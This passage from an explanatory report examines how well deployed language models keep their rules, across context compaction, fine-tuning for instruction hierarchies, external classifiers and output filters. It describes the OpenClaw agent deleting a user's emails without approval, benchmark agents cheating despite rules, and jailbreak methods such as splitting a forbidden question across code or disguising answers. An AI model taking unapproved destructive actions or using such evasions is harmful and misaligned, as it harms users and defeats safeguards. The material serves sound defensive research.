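When a long task nears a model's token limit, the software usually asks a model to summarise the work so far, discards the original messages and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from the gradual weakening of a rule in a long text. A weakened rule is still in the model's input and may affect the next reply, but a rule that the summary omits has no further influence unless someone restates it.

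Whether a rule survives compaction depends partly on where it was written. OpenCode, an open-source program for running coding agents, puts the summary into a fresh context along with the original system prompt. If the shop's software does the same, the refund sentence survives every compaction. A manager's message in the middle of a conversation, such as "Hold all refunds on this order until the courier replies", can be lost if the summary omits it.

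Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used OpenCode to study agents rebuilding existing programs from scratch. The first user message contained three rules against cheating: no copying of the original program, no internet access, and no solution derived from the original. The summarising prompt explicitly called for constraints that should persist, but the first summary still omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary was based on the previous one, and nothing restored a rule once it was lost.

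Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules each, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The two GPT models also compacted many times per run at the lowest threshold, so they may account for a large share of the later summaries and exaggerate the upward trend. Agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why they began.

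The loss hardly showed in task scores, which for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with how early the software compacted the conversation. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but a rule that existed only in the conversation isn't in those files.

Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary kept 81 percent of the instructions. It lost 6.2 percent of those about what to build, 35.9 percent of those about how to work, and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. The refund limit is the last kind of instruction, since an assistant can process refunds without it.

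Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found much heavier losses: on average, only 17 percent of rules survived summarisation. They mostly tested smaller, openly available models and inserted rules into long histories, many of them assembled from separate conversations. Their average is therefore a poor estimate for a leading model on a single coherent task, but their comparisons between conditions are more useful. In one set of agent histories, the best summarisers kept about 90 percent of the rules from 10,000-token histories and far fewer from 100,000-token ones. Rules near the end usually survived more often than rules near the beginning. Putting "This is an important constraint:" in front of a rule raised one summariser's retention from 9.1 to 22.0 percent.

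### The OpenClaw incident

The best-known case of a lost instruction involves OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can act on its user's accounts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, posted on X that OpenClaw had started deleting her emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) and other outlets reported her post.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* includes more of what she wrote. She had asked the agent to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting emails, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer where it was working. She called it a "rookie mistake".

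Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes both the account of the events and this explanation to her. She was not certain that compaction was the only cause. Before the incident, she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's text files, but she wrote that she might have missed something.

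According to TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company Kore.ai, the agent deleted or archived more than 200 emails and later said yes when Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction. Her explanation could still be right, because a model can give that answer whether or not the instruction was in its context when it deleted the emails. But the answer would also fit a failure of the kind Zhu and Yuan describe, in which a model can repeat a rule that it doesn't apply.

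Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could produce this result. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it received a message such as "continue", which did not approve any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent).

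The experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible but doesn't show what happened to her inbox. The agent may also have made some of the deletions because it mistook the message to continue for permission.

### How small lapse rates add up

Suppose a customer keeps asking for an improper refund, and the assistant has a 0.5 percent chance of paying at each turn. If the turns are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one improper refund in 100 turns as

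1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39

or about 39 percent.

Turns in a real conversation are not independent, because they share a customer and a history. Suppose that 5 percent of customers have found wording that works 10 percent of the time, and that the assistant never pays anyone else improperly. The average lapse rate is still 0.5 percent at every turn, but only about 5 percent of 100-turn conversations contain improper refunds, with about ten in each. Depending on how the lapses cluster, anywhere from 0.5 to 50 percent of 100-turn conversations could go wrong at the same average rate. The expected number of improper refunds is 50 per 100 conversations in every case, so a shop can estimate its losses without assuming independence.

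The rate may also change as the conversation goes on. Let *p*ₜ be the chance of a lapse at turn *t* when there has been none before. The chance of at least one lapse in *n* turns is then

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ⋯ (1 − *p*ₙ)

If *p*ₜ starts at 0.5 percent and rises by a hundredth of a percentage point with each turn, the chance of at least one failure over 100 turns is about 63 percent, compared with 39 percent if *p*ₜ stays at 0.5 percent. Short tests measure the early rate, so they would give the shop far too low an estimate.

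An improper refund that stays in the model's context can make a second and third more likely, but it can't change the chance that the conversation contains at least one, because the first has already happened. Smaller concessions, such as agreeing that the customer deserves an exception, could raise the chance of the first improper refund.

### Repeating the rule

Since the rule may be far back in the conversation or missing from it, an obvious remedy is to restate it. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, and sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13.

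When a model broke a rule, Zhu and Yuan gave it a reminder. This fully restored compliance in 53 percent of cases for Gemini and in 67 to 100 percent for the other models that had failed. They also tried a stronger procedure that put the rule into every turn, rewrote it as a condition a program could check, and had the model retry up to twice if its reply failed. At turn 12, this raised Gemini's pass rate from 54.0 to 78.4 percent and GPT-5.4's from 96.0 to 99.2 percent. Putting the rule into every turn accounted for 62 percent of the improvement and used about 13 percent more tokens.

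The shop's software could easily add the refund sentence after every customer message, and because ordinary code would do this, the sentence would certainly be there. The rule would then no longer be far back in the conversation or lost in a careless summary. But the customer's arguments and the assistant's earlier concessions would remain, and the model could still disregard a rule it had just received.

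### Keeping the list of rules in outside code

A fixed sentence isn't enough when rules change during a conversation, for example when a manager approves one refund and puts another on hold. The software then has to supply an up-to-date list. In Varshney and Yadav's tests, an accurate list of current rules at every turn raised Llama-3.1-8B's obedience from 79.9 to 87.7 percent. When the list also included withdrawn rules, under a heading with an instruction not to follow them, the model followed withdrawn rules 38.0 percent of the time, up from 13.0 percent without any list. For a small model at least, the list should contain only the rules in force.

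An outdated list of rules can be worse than no list. Zhu and Yuan tested seven models on five conversations in which the user had changed or withdrawn a rule. With only the conversation to go on, the models followed the old rule in 1 of 35 replies. When the software kept supplying a list that contained the old rule, they followed it in 26 of 35. When the list was revised, they never followed the old rule.

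Someone or something therefore has to keep the list correct. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and copy any lasting rule into a separate list, which the software then attached to every summary. The list captured 90 to 95 percent of the rules. In a test with two possible answers, the share of replies that followed the rule rose from about 54 percent, little better than guessing, to between 93 and 96 percent. But the small model is itself a soft control. It missed some rules, and it might add a customer's message such as "the manager says refunds up to 200 dollars are fine today" to the list.

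The shop can avoid this weakness for approvals by having code copy the current entries from the managers' approval record into the context before each reply, so that no model has to interpret the conversation. The assistant is then more likely to tell customers the truth about their refunds. Even if it ignores those entries, the branch in `issue_refund` still blocks an unapproved 80-dollar payment.

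## Can fine-tuning turn an instruction into a fixed limit?

Code can put the refund rule in the model's input before every reply, but the model can still fail to follow it. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights so that the assistant declines large refunds by default. A rule learned this way takes up no tokens in the conversation, and compaction can't remove it. But the model still computes its scores from everything the customer has written, so the rule remains a learned tendency rather than a fixed limit.

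The shop could train a model on its own rule. More often, companies that develop models train them to obey system prompts in general, since they can't know what rules their customers will write. Researchers have also redesigned models so that instructions and data enter as different vectors.

### Training in one shop's rule

Context distillation can move a rule into a model's weights by training the model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, used it for tasks such as summarising a text. They gave a model an extra system message telling it to treat any instructions in the text as data. They collected its answers, used GPT-4 to find and discard those that followed an instruction planted in the text, and trained the model on the rest without the extra message.

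The shop could do the same with its refund rule. It would generate thousands of customer conversations, have the model answer them under a strict prompt, and use code to discard every answer that granted too large a refund. It would then train the model on the remaining answers without the rule in the prompt.

Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. Suppose again that only two tokens matter, with Δ the score gap in favour of declining. At a temperature of 1, the quantity that DPO tries to reduce for one training conversation is

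loss = log(1 + exp(−β(Δ_new − Δ_old)))

Here Δ_old is the gap before training, Δ_new is the gap after it, and β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The loss falls as the gap widens in favour of declining. The total loss is a sum over the training conversations, so it has no term for a message outside that set. Training usually affects such messages too, often in the right direction, but measuring the effect requires running the model.

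The manager's exception is harder to train in than the limit. Managers approve refunds case by case, so the assistant must still find out from the context whether a particular refund was approved, and a customer can falsely claim approval there.

### Training models to obey system prompts in general

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed teaching models an instruction hierarchy, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow it. In some training examples, they split a request between messages of different rank, and the model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones. In others, the instructions conflicted, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if it couldn't proceed.

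Training on these examples improved resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt by 63 percent, compared with a model fine-tuned without them. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks, messages meant to get around a model's safety training, by more than 30 percent, even though the training contained none. Explaining the hierarchy in a system message, without the training, helped much less. The trained model did worse on two sets of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks or probing questions. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

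*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends this training, using five ranks that run from the platform's own rules down to text from tools. A model with *k* ranks has to learn the order of *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so five ranks give ten pairs.

*HIPO* (2026) treats obedience to the system prompt as a constraint during training and describes this as guaranteeing compliance. The training problem has roughly this form:

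maximise average usefulness, subject to average compliance ≥ τ

A constraint on an average is not a guarantee in the sense used here. If compliance averages 0.99 over the training conversations, the model may still break the rule at every opportunity in one conversation out of a hundred, and the average does not guarantee any level of compliance in conversations outside the training set.

General training of this kind also leaves the shop's rule in the prompt, where it can still lose effect as the conversation gets longer. Kariyappa and Suh gave Gemma-4-31B-IT, a 2026 model, a system prompt that allowed only English, then asked it to rewrite its previous reply in French. With one unrelated exchange between the rule and the request, the model kept to English in 61.7 percent of tests. With eight exchanges in between, it never did. When asked directly, it still identified the conflict almost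 every time.

### RealGuardrails

Much research on system prompts has used short, artificial rules. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead built their dataset, RealGuardrails, from prompts people had written for working assistants. The prompts came from OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish customised versions of ChatGPT, and from HuggingChat, a similar service run by Hugging Face. Each prompt contained 5.1 checkable rules on average.

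After filtering, the researchers had 1,850 prompts for training and held back 14 for testing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the rules in each training prompt and wrote about five user messages that conflicted with them and five that didn't, giving 18,497 messages. GPT-4o, with access to tools such as web search, wrote the answers for the model to imitate. For DPO, the researchers paired 9,968 of these answers with worse ones from a smaller model, Mistral 7B. They mixed both the answers and the pairs with other public training data.

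The test had 239 handwritten cases, some compatible with the system prompt and some conflicting with it, and 504 cases designed to distract the model with repeated examples of an unrelated task. GPT-4o graded the answers and agreed with the researchers' labels on 94 percent of a sample of 134. Mu and colleagues also used existing tests covering rule-following, attacks on a secret password, and formatting rules. The table gives the scores of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in percent.

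| Version | Handwritten | Distractors | Rule-following | Password attacks | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 47.3 | 61.9 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 66.2 |
| As released, with guidance | 57.7 | 78.8 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 77.2 |
| Trained on example answers | 50.6 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| DPO only | 72.0 | 83.3 | 58.0 | 46.9 | 77.0 |
| Example answers, then DPO | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 83.8 |
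| Both kinds of training, with guidance | 68.2 | 83.9 | 86.6 | 79.7 | 85.1 |

Combining both kinds of training improved every score, and the resulting model beat GPT-4o mini on all five tests. It still failed a third of the handwritten cases. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o3-mini, failed about one in six.

"Guidance" in the table means classifier-free guidance, which changes how the software uses the scores but leaves the weights alone. The software runs the model twice for each token, once with the system prompt and once without it (or without its detailed rules), and exaggerates the difference:

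*z* = *z*_without + γ(*z*_with − *z*_without)

Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary scores, and a higher value strengthens the system prompt's effect. In the refund example, a persuasive message left a gap of 2 in favour of declining, and the gap would have been −2 without the rule. With γ at 1.5, the gap becomes −2 + 1.5 × 4 = 4, and the chance of approving drops from about 12 to 1.8 percent. But if a customer finds a message that cancels the rule's effect, the scores with and without the rule are the same, so guidance changes nothing.

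Guidance helped the released model much more than the fully trained one. The reported gains come from the best setting for each test, so a team that had to choose one setting in advance should expect smaller gains.

Mu and colleagues concluded that current techniques do not ensure that models follow their system prompts. Part of their evidence came from a test without conflicts or attacks, in which they added between 1 and 20 conditional rules to the prompt for an adventure game. The models' pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew.

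### Results on a newer model

A year later, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI reported better results in *IH-Challenge* (2026). They trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which samples a model's answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. In their definition of the hierarchy, *B* is the set of responses that comply with all the higher-ranked messages, and *C* is the set that comply with the next message. The model should choose a response that is in both sets if there is one, and otherwise ignore the conflicting instruction and choose from *B*. No response can both obey the shop's limit and pay an unapproved 80 dollars, so the assistant should ignore the request to pay.

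Each training task had a higher-ranked rule, a short Python program to check the answer, and a blank space for an attack. Another model filled the space by proposing a message, testing it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revising it. As GPT-5-Mini improved, the attacks had to become stronger to succeed. The Python program checks every training answer exactly, much as the branch in `issue_refund` checks every payment. But the program runs only during training, and only the model's weights remain afterwards.

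Training raised GPT-5-Mini's scores on RealGuardrails from 82 to 89 percent on the handwritten cases and from 88 to 95 percent on the distractors. In 2025, Mu and colleagues measured 64.4 and 48.2 percent for GPT-4o mini, although differences in grading could account for some of the gap. Training also raised GPT-5-Mini's score on a fixed set of prompt injections at OpenAI from 44 to 100 percent.

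People who could adapt their attacks still made the trained model break its rules. Guo and colleagues hired 127 testers and offered a bounty, usually 510 dollars, to be shared among those who broke a given kind of rule. The testers succeeded on 36.2 percent of their assigned tasks before the training, with about 33 attempts per task, and on 11.7 percent after it, with about 52 attempts. Training therefore made the model much harder to break, but people could still find new attacks that worked, despite its perfect score on a fixed set.

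### Marking instructions and data inside the model

A chat template marks roles only at the edges of each message, and the role probes described earlier showed that writing style can outweigh those markers. Some researchers therefore mark every token. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add a learned vector to each token's starting vector. The added vector depends on whether the token belongs to system text, user text, outside data or the model's own output. They reported average robustness gains of up to 15.75 percent on one benchmark and 18.68 percent on another.

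In later, less favourable tests, Mu and colleagues found that these vectors tended to help slightly but sometimes did harm. They found no clear improvement against adversarial messages across four base models.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the starting vectors of data tokens. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees, so (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The word "refund" then has one vector in an instruction and another in a receipt. The deployer's code determines which text counts as data, and an attacker can't change that by typing a marker.

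The researchers fine-tuned six models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on ordinary instructions and no examples of attacks. They measured separation by checking whether a model carried out an unrelated command placed among its instructions but ignored the same command in the data. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. Average success rates for commands planted in data fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one test and from 45 to 36 percent on another.

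ASIDE's rotation removes the overlap between starting vectors that the inseparability theorem relies on, but attention still mixes instructions and data in later layers. A model can therefore represent the source of a text clearly and still act on it wrongly. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100 percent accuracy from the start, yet attacks on a password still succeeded 36.6 percent of the time, down from 49.9 percent.

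ASIDE would suit the shop's uploaded receipts, which the assistant should only read. A customer's message is harder to classify as instructions or data, because the assistant should act on a request for 30 dollars and decline one for 80. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges with two roles, and suggest further rotations for systems with more roles.

### Side effects of training

Fine-tuning for one behaviour can damage another, because both depend on the same weights. Mu and colleagues found that training on example answers alone cut Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's distractor score from 61.9 to 29.2 percent while greatly improving its resistance to password attacks. DPO alone raised the distractor score but weakened resistance to password attacks. A developer who tested only the behaviour they had trained would have missed the damage in either case.

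Training against attacks can also make a model refuse too much. Guo and colleagues included tasks in which refusing a harmless request counted as a failure. Without those tasks, the model's robustness score rose from 94.1 to 95.7 percent, but its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent. Even with them, a judge preferred the model's chat answers to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66 percent of comparisons, down from 71 percent.

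Fine-tuning can also damage behaviour that seems unrelated to the training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Training an assistant to decline large refunds is far milder than that, so these results don't predict the same outcome, but they give the shop a reason to repeat its other safety tests after any fine-tuning.

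### Changing and checking a trained rule

If the limit is in a configuration file, the shop can raise it to 75 dollars by editing one number. Changing a trained limit requires new example conversations, another training run and another round of tests, and the assistant may still apply the old limit in some conversations. The shop also has to repeat this work when it moves to a different model.

Nobody can read the limit from the model's weights, because fine-tuning adjusts a large number of them slightly and none is labelled `max_refund`. An engineer can request refunds of 49, 50 and 51 dollars and see where the answer changes, but it might change at a different amount for a customer with a different story. Asking the assistant for its limit is also unreliable, because models can state a rule correctly and then break it.

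The shop would still need a lower bound on Δ for every message a customer could send before it could treat the trained rule as a guarantee, and none of these training methods provides one. Guo and colleagues froze the trained GPT-5-Mini and used reinforcement learning to train another model to make it break its rules. The attacker seldom succeeded at first, but its success rate rose as its training went on. Fine-tuning should therefore reduce the number of improper refunds the shop pays, but the shop still wouldn't know how often a persistent customer could get one.

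## What can external classifiers and output filters guarantee?

The shop can also check the assistant's messages before anyone receives them, without changing the assistant's weights. An external classifier does this with a second learned model, so it has an error rate. An output filter uses ordinary code and always gives the same result for the same text, but it can only test for what a programmer has specified.

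### A second model with a threshold

A classifier for the shop might estimate the probability that each of the assistant's replies promises too large a refund. Developers often build such classifiers by fine-tuning a language model. Meta's Llama Guard models, for example, output "safe" or "unsafe" as their first token, and *TWGuard* (2026) uses that token's probability as a score. Code then blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. The classifier is still a soft control, because the score comes from learned weights.

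The classifier's advantage is that it is separate from the conversation. It has no history of concessions to the customer, and its only task is to judge. If it reads only the assistant's replies, the customer can influence it only through what the assistant writes.

Lowering a classifier's threshold for blocking catches more violations but also blocks more acceptable messages. Suppose a classifier checks a million messages, and 0.1 percent of them, or 1,000, break the rule. If it detects 99 percent of violations, it misses 10. If it also flags 0.5 percent of the other 999,000 messages, it blocks 4,995 acceptable ones. The table adds two invented thresholds for comparison.

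| Threshold | Violations detected | False alarm rate | Violations missed | Messages wrongly blocked | Share of blocked messages that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 3% | 1 | 29,970 | 3% |
| Middle | 99% | 0.5% | 10 | 4,995 | 17% |
| High | 90% | 0.05% | 100 | about 500 | 64% |

At the middle threshold, about five of every six blocked messages are acceptable, even though the classifier is right more than 99 percent of the time, because acceptable messages outnumber violations by 999 to 1. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports the same effect in citation-checking software, where about 24 of every 25 entries that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms if 2 percent of entries are faulty.

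Error rates also depend on the language and topic of a request. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10 percent of requests for misinformation in Igbo, while its rate in other languages was often above 30 to 50 percent. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier with no task-specific training that wrongly flagged 85 of 238 lawful questions containing risky keywords, such as questions about what the criminal law forbids. A developer who tested a classifier only on typical English messages could badly misjudge how often it misses harmful requests and how often it flags harmless ones.

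### What a better threshold cannot fix

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that the information available to a classifier limits its performance. For any miss rate there is a lowest possible false alarm rate, and no threshold, combination of classifiers or surrounding code can get below it with the same information. For instance, a classifier that reads only the reply "I've refunded your 80 dollars" cannot determine whether a manager approved the refund. Giving it the approval record could reduce both kinds of error at once.

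Adding a second classifier is another common remedy. The chance that a violation gets past both is

*P*(both miss) = *P*(first misses) × *P*(second misses, given that the first missed)

If each of two classifiers misses 1 percent of violations and their errors are independent, both miss 0.01 percent. But classifiers trained on similar data tend to miss the same messages. If the second misses 30 percent of the violations that get past the first, the combined rate is 0.3 percent, and if it misses all of them, the rate is still 1 percent. Customers who keep rewording a message until it gets through are in effect searching for these shared errors. A second classifier also adds false alarms. If either classifier can block a message and each has an independent false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, together they wrongly block nearly 10,000 messages in a million.

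### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most extensively tested classifiers of this kind protect Anthropic's Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each category of content, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned one classifier on inputs and another on outputs.

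Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. No submitted method produced answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to use.

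A later version, aimed only at chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased computing costs by 23.7 percent. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public challenge that followed. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but by the end four participants had, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

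*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two general ways past this design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question across harmless-looking pieces of computer code and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that a classifier reading only the output found nothing wrong. These methods made the model less capable. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and to 49 percent under another.

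The researchers therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input. To reduce compute, they added a first stage that uses less of it and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the internal vectors of the model it protects. The table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

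| System | Computing cost of the classifiers, relative to the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in computing, where Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system adds about 1 percent to what a model needs to run. The refusal rate improved less than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025, but they measured the previous generation at 0.073 percent.

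The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If the attempts were independent, a system with that same rate would still produce one or none about 12 percent of the time. The result also depends on who is attacking. Experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe.

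The probe is useful because its mistakes differ from those of the external classifier. On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the external classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. The probe reads the assistant's own vectors, so a check can make different errors without being a separate model.

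These results don't transfer easily to refunds. A customer of the shop profits if the system misses even one improper refund, whereas someone building a weapon needs correct answers to many questions, so a system that occasionally lets an answer through can still be a serious obstacle.

### Choosing which errors to accept

A developer may accept blocking more harmless requests to miss fewer harmful ones. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers for its Claude Fable 5 model to block some requests that are probably harmless. After Amazon researchers reported a way around the classifiers, Anthropic trained a new one that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but flags routine programming work more often.

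The company was even stricter in biology, where it blocked almost all queries when it launched the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier later reduced these interventions by about 85 percent. When a request to Fable 5 is wrongly flagged, a less capable model answers it instead. The shop could similarly pass flagged conversations to an employee, who would have to read about 6,000 per million messages at the middle threshold.

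### Certifying an error rate

A classifier can come with a statistical guarantee about its misses, under a strong assumption. Suppose the shop collects *n* messages that break the rule, scores them all, and sets the threshold just below the lowest score. If the next violation comes from the same source as the collected ones, each of the *n* + 1 messages is equally likely to have the lowest score. The chance that the new one scores lowest, and so gets through, is therefore at most

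1 / (*n* + 1)

With 99 examples the limit is 1 percent. With fewer, no threshold based on their scores can guarantee that limit, so the only way to meet it is to block everything. Ray notes that this kind of certificate, which statisticians call conformal, may require doing so.

The limit is an average over violations like those in the collection, so it does not apply to any particular message. An attacker who looks for low-scoring wordings breaks the assumption that new violations resemble the collected ones. Blocking also changes later messages, because a customer whose message is blocked will try another. Ray shows that error rates measured on fixed messages, or in conversations without a classifier, may therefore not predict how the whole system performs.

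Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for a guarantee that doesn't depend on sampling. They trained three classifiers for toxic language and recorded the internal vector that each produced for 10,000 toxic texts. They then drew a box around those vectors, with a lower limit *l*ᵢ and an upper limit *u*ᵢ for each coordinate. The classifier's last step multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight *w*ᵢ and adds a constant *b*, so its lowest possible score in the box is

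*z*_min = Σᵢ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*

If *z*_min were above the threshold, the classifier would flag every vector in the box. All three classifiers failed this test, even with several smaller boxes. The failures are points in vector space, and the method cannot convert them back into text. Some may lie in parts of a box that no real message would reach. The test therefore shows that these classifiers lack a guarantee, but not that anyone could exploit the gaps.

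### The defence trilemma

*The Defense Trilemma* considers a different arrangement, in which a wrapper rewrites prompts before the model receives them. It proves that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- **Completeness:** every rewritten prompt is safe.

To see why, let each prompt be a number *x* from 0 to 1 that is also its harm score, and call a prompt safe if *x* is below 0.5. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. These numbers approach 0.5, so by continuity the wrapper must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though it isn't safe. The general proof uses the same argument for any connected space, meaning one that doesn't split into separate pieces.

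Taken alone, this result concerns only prompts exactly at the threshold, and a developer can set the threshold low enough for those to be harmless. Leaving a whole region of unsafe prompts requires a further condition,

*G* > ℓ(*K* + 1)

Here *G* is how steeply harm rises as prompts cross the threshold, ℓ is the most harm can change per unit of distance the wrapper moves a prompt, and *K* is the most the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts. If harm rises faster than rewriting can reduce it, some prompts above the threshold stay above it.

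The paper's introduction mentions input classifiers among the defences it considers, but it later lists output filters, fixed blocklists and classifiers that reject prompts as exclusions from its theorem. On the number line, a rule that leaves everything below 0.5 unchanged and replaces everything else with 0 is complete and preserves utility, but it isn't continuous, because 0.4999 stays where it is and 0.5 jumps to 0. A classifier that answers some messages with a standard refusal works this way. Such a classifier isn't necessarily reliable, even though the theorem doesn't apply to it, because the rule on the number line uses the true harm score and a real classifier only has an estimate.

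### Word lists and patterns

Some rules about text are exact enough for ordinary code to check, such as Baracaldo's example of a list of forbidden words. Code can also use a regular expression, a formula for a pattern of characters, to find text with a fixed layout, such as a US social security number.

The shop might use this one to catch large refunds in the assistant's replies:

```
\$(\d+)
```

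An output filter can search each reply for a dollar sign followed by one or more digits and block the reply if those digits make a number above 50. This guarantees that no reply containing "$80" gets through, whatever the customer has written.

But the filter only guarantees that certain strings of characters are blocked, while the shop needs to stop the assistant from promising money. The filter lets through "eighty dollars", "80 USD" and "the full price of your lamp". It also lets through "$1,200", because it stops reading at the comma and treats the amount as 1. And it blocks "Your lamp cost $80, so I need to ask a manager", which is what the assistant should say. A programmer can fix the comma error with a better pattern and confirm the fix with one test. But no list of patterns will cover every way of promising money, especially when a customer can ask the assistant to put brackets between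 every character of its answer, as some of the attackers in Cunningham and colleagues' tests did.

### Checking text as it appears

Most chat services display a reply while the model is still writing it. A filter that waits for the whole reply prevents this. At 50 tokens a second, a customer would wait six seconds to see a 300-token answer. Screening the customer's message first adds less delay, and *COGNIT-Guard* gives a typical limit of under 50 milliseconds for such a check, but the check can't catch what the assistant then writes.

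The alternative is to check the reply in pieces. A pattern filter must then hold back any text that could begin a match. After "$8", for example, it must wait because the next character could be a zero. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to estimate after each token whether the full answer would be harmful, so that the software could stop the answer partway, though it could not take back what the user had already read. In their test of the prototype, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak depended on this error.

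Scores fluctuate from token to token, so Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on an average over 16 tokens to keep a single high score from blocking a harmless answer. This suits long technical instructions, but a promise of 80 dollars takes only a few tokens, and averaging them with the surrounding text could lower its score.

### Constrained decoding

Instead of checking text after the model has written it, software can prevent the model from writing certain text at all. In constrained decoding, the deployer supplies a grammar that describes every acceptable output. Before each token, ordinary code works out which tokens could still lead to an acceptable output, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. If *A* is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a token *i* in *A* is

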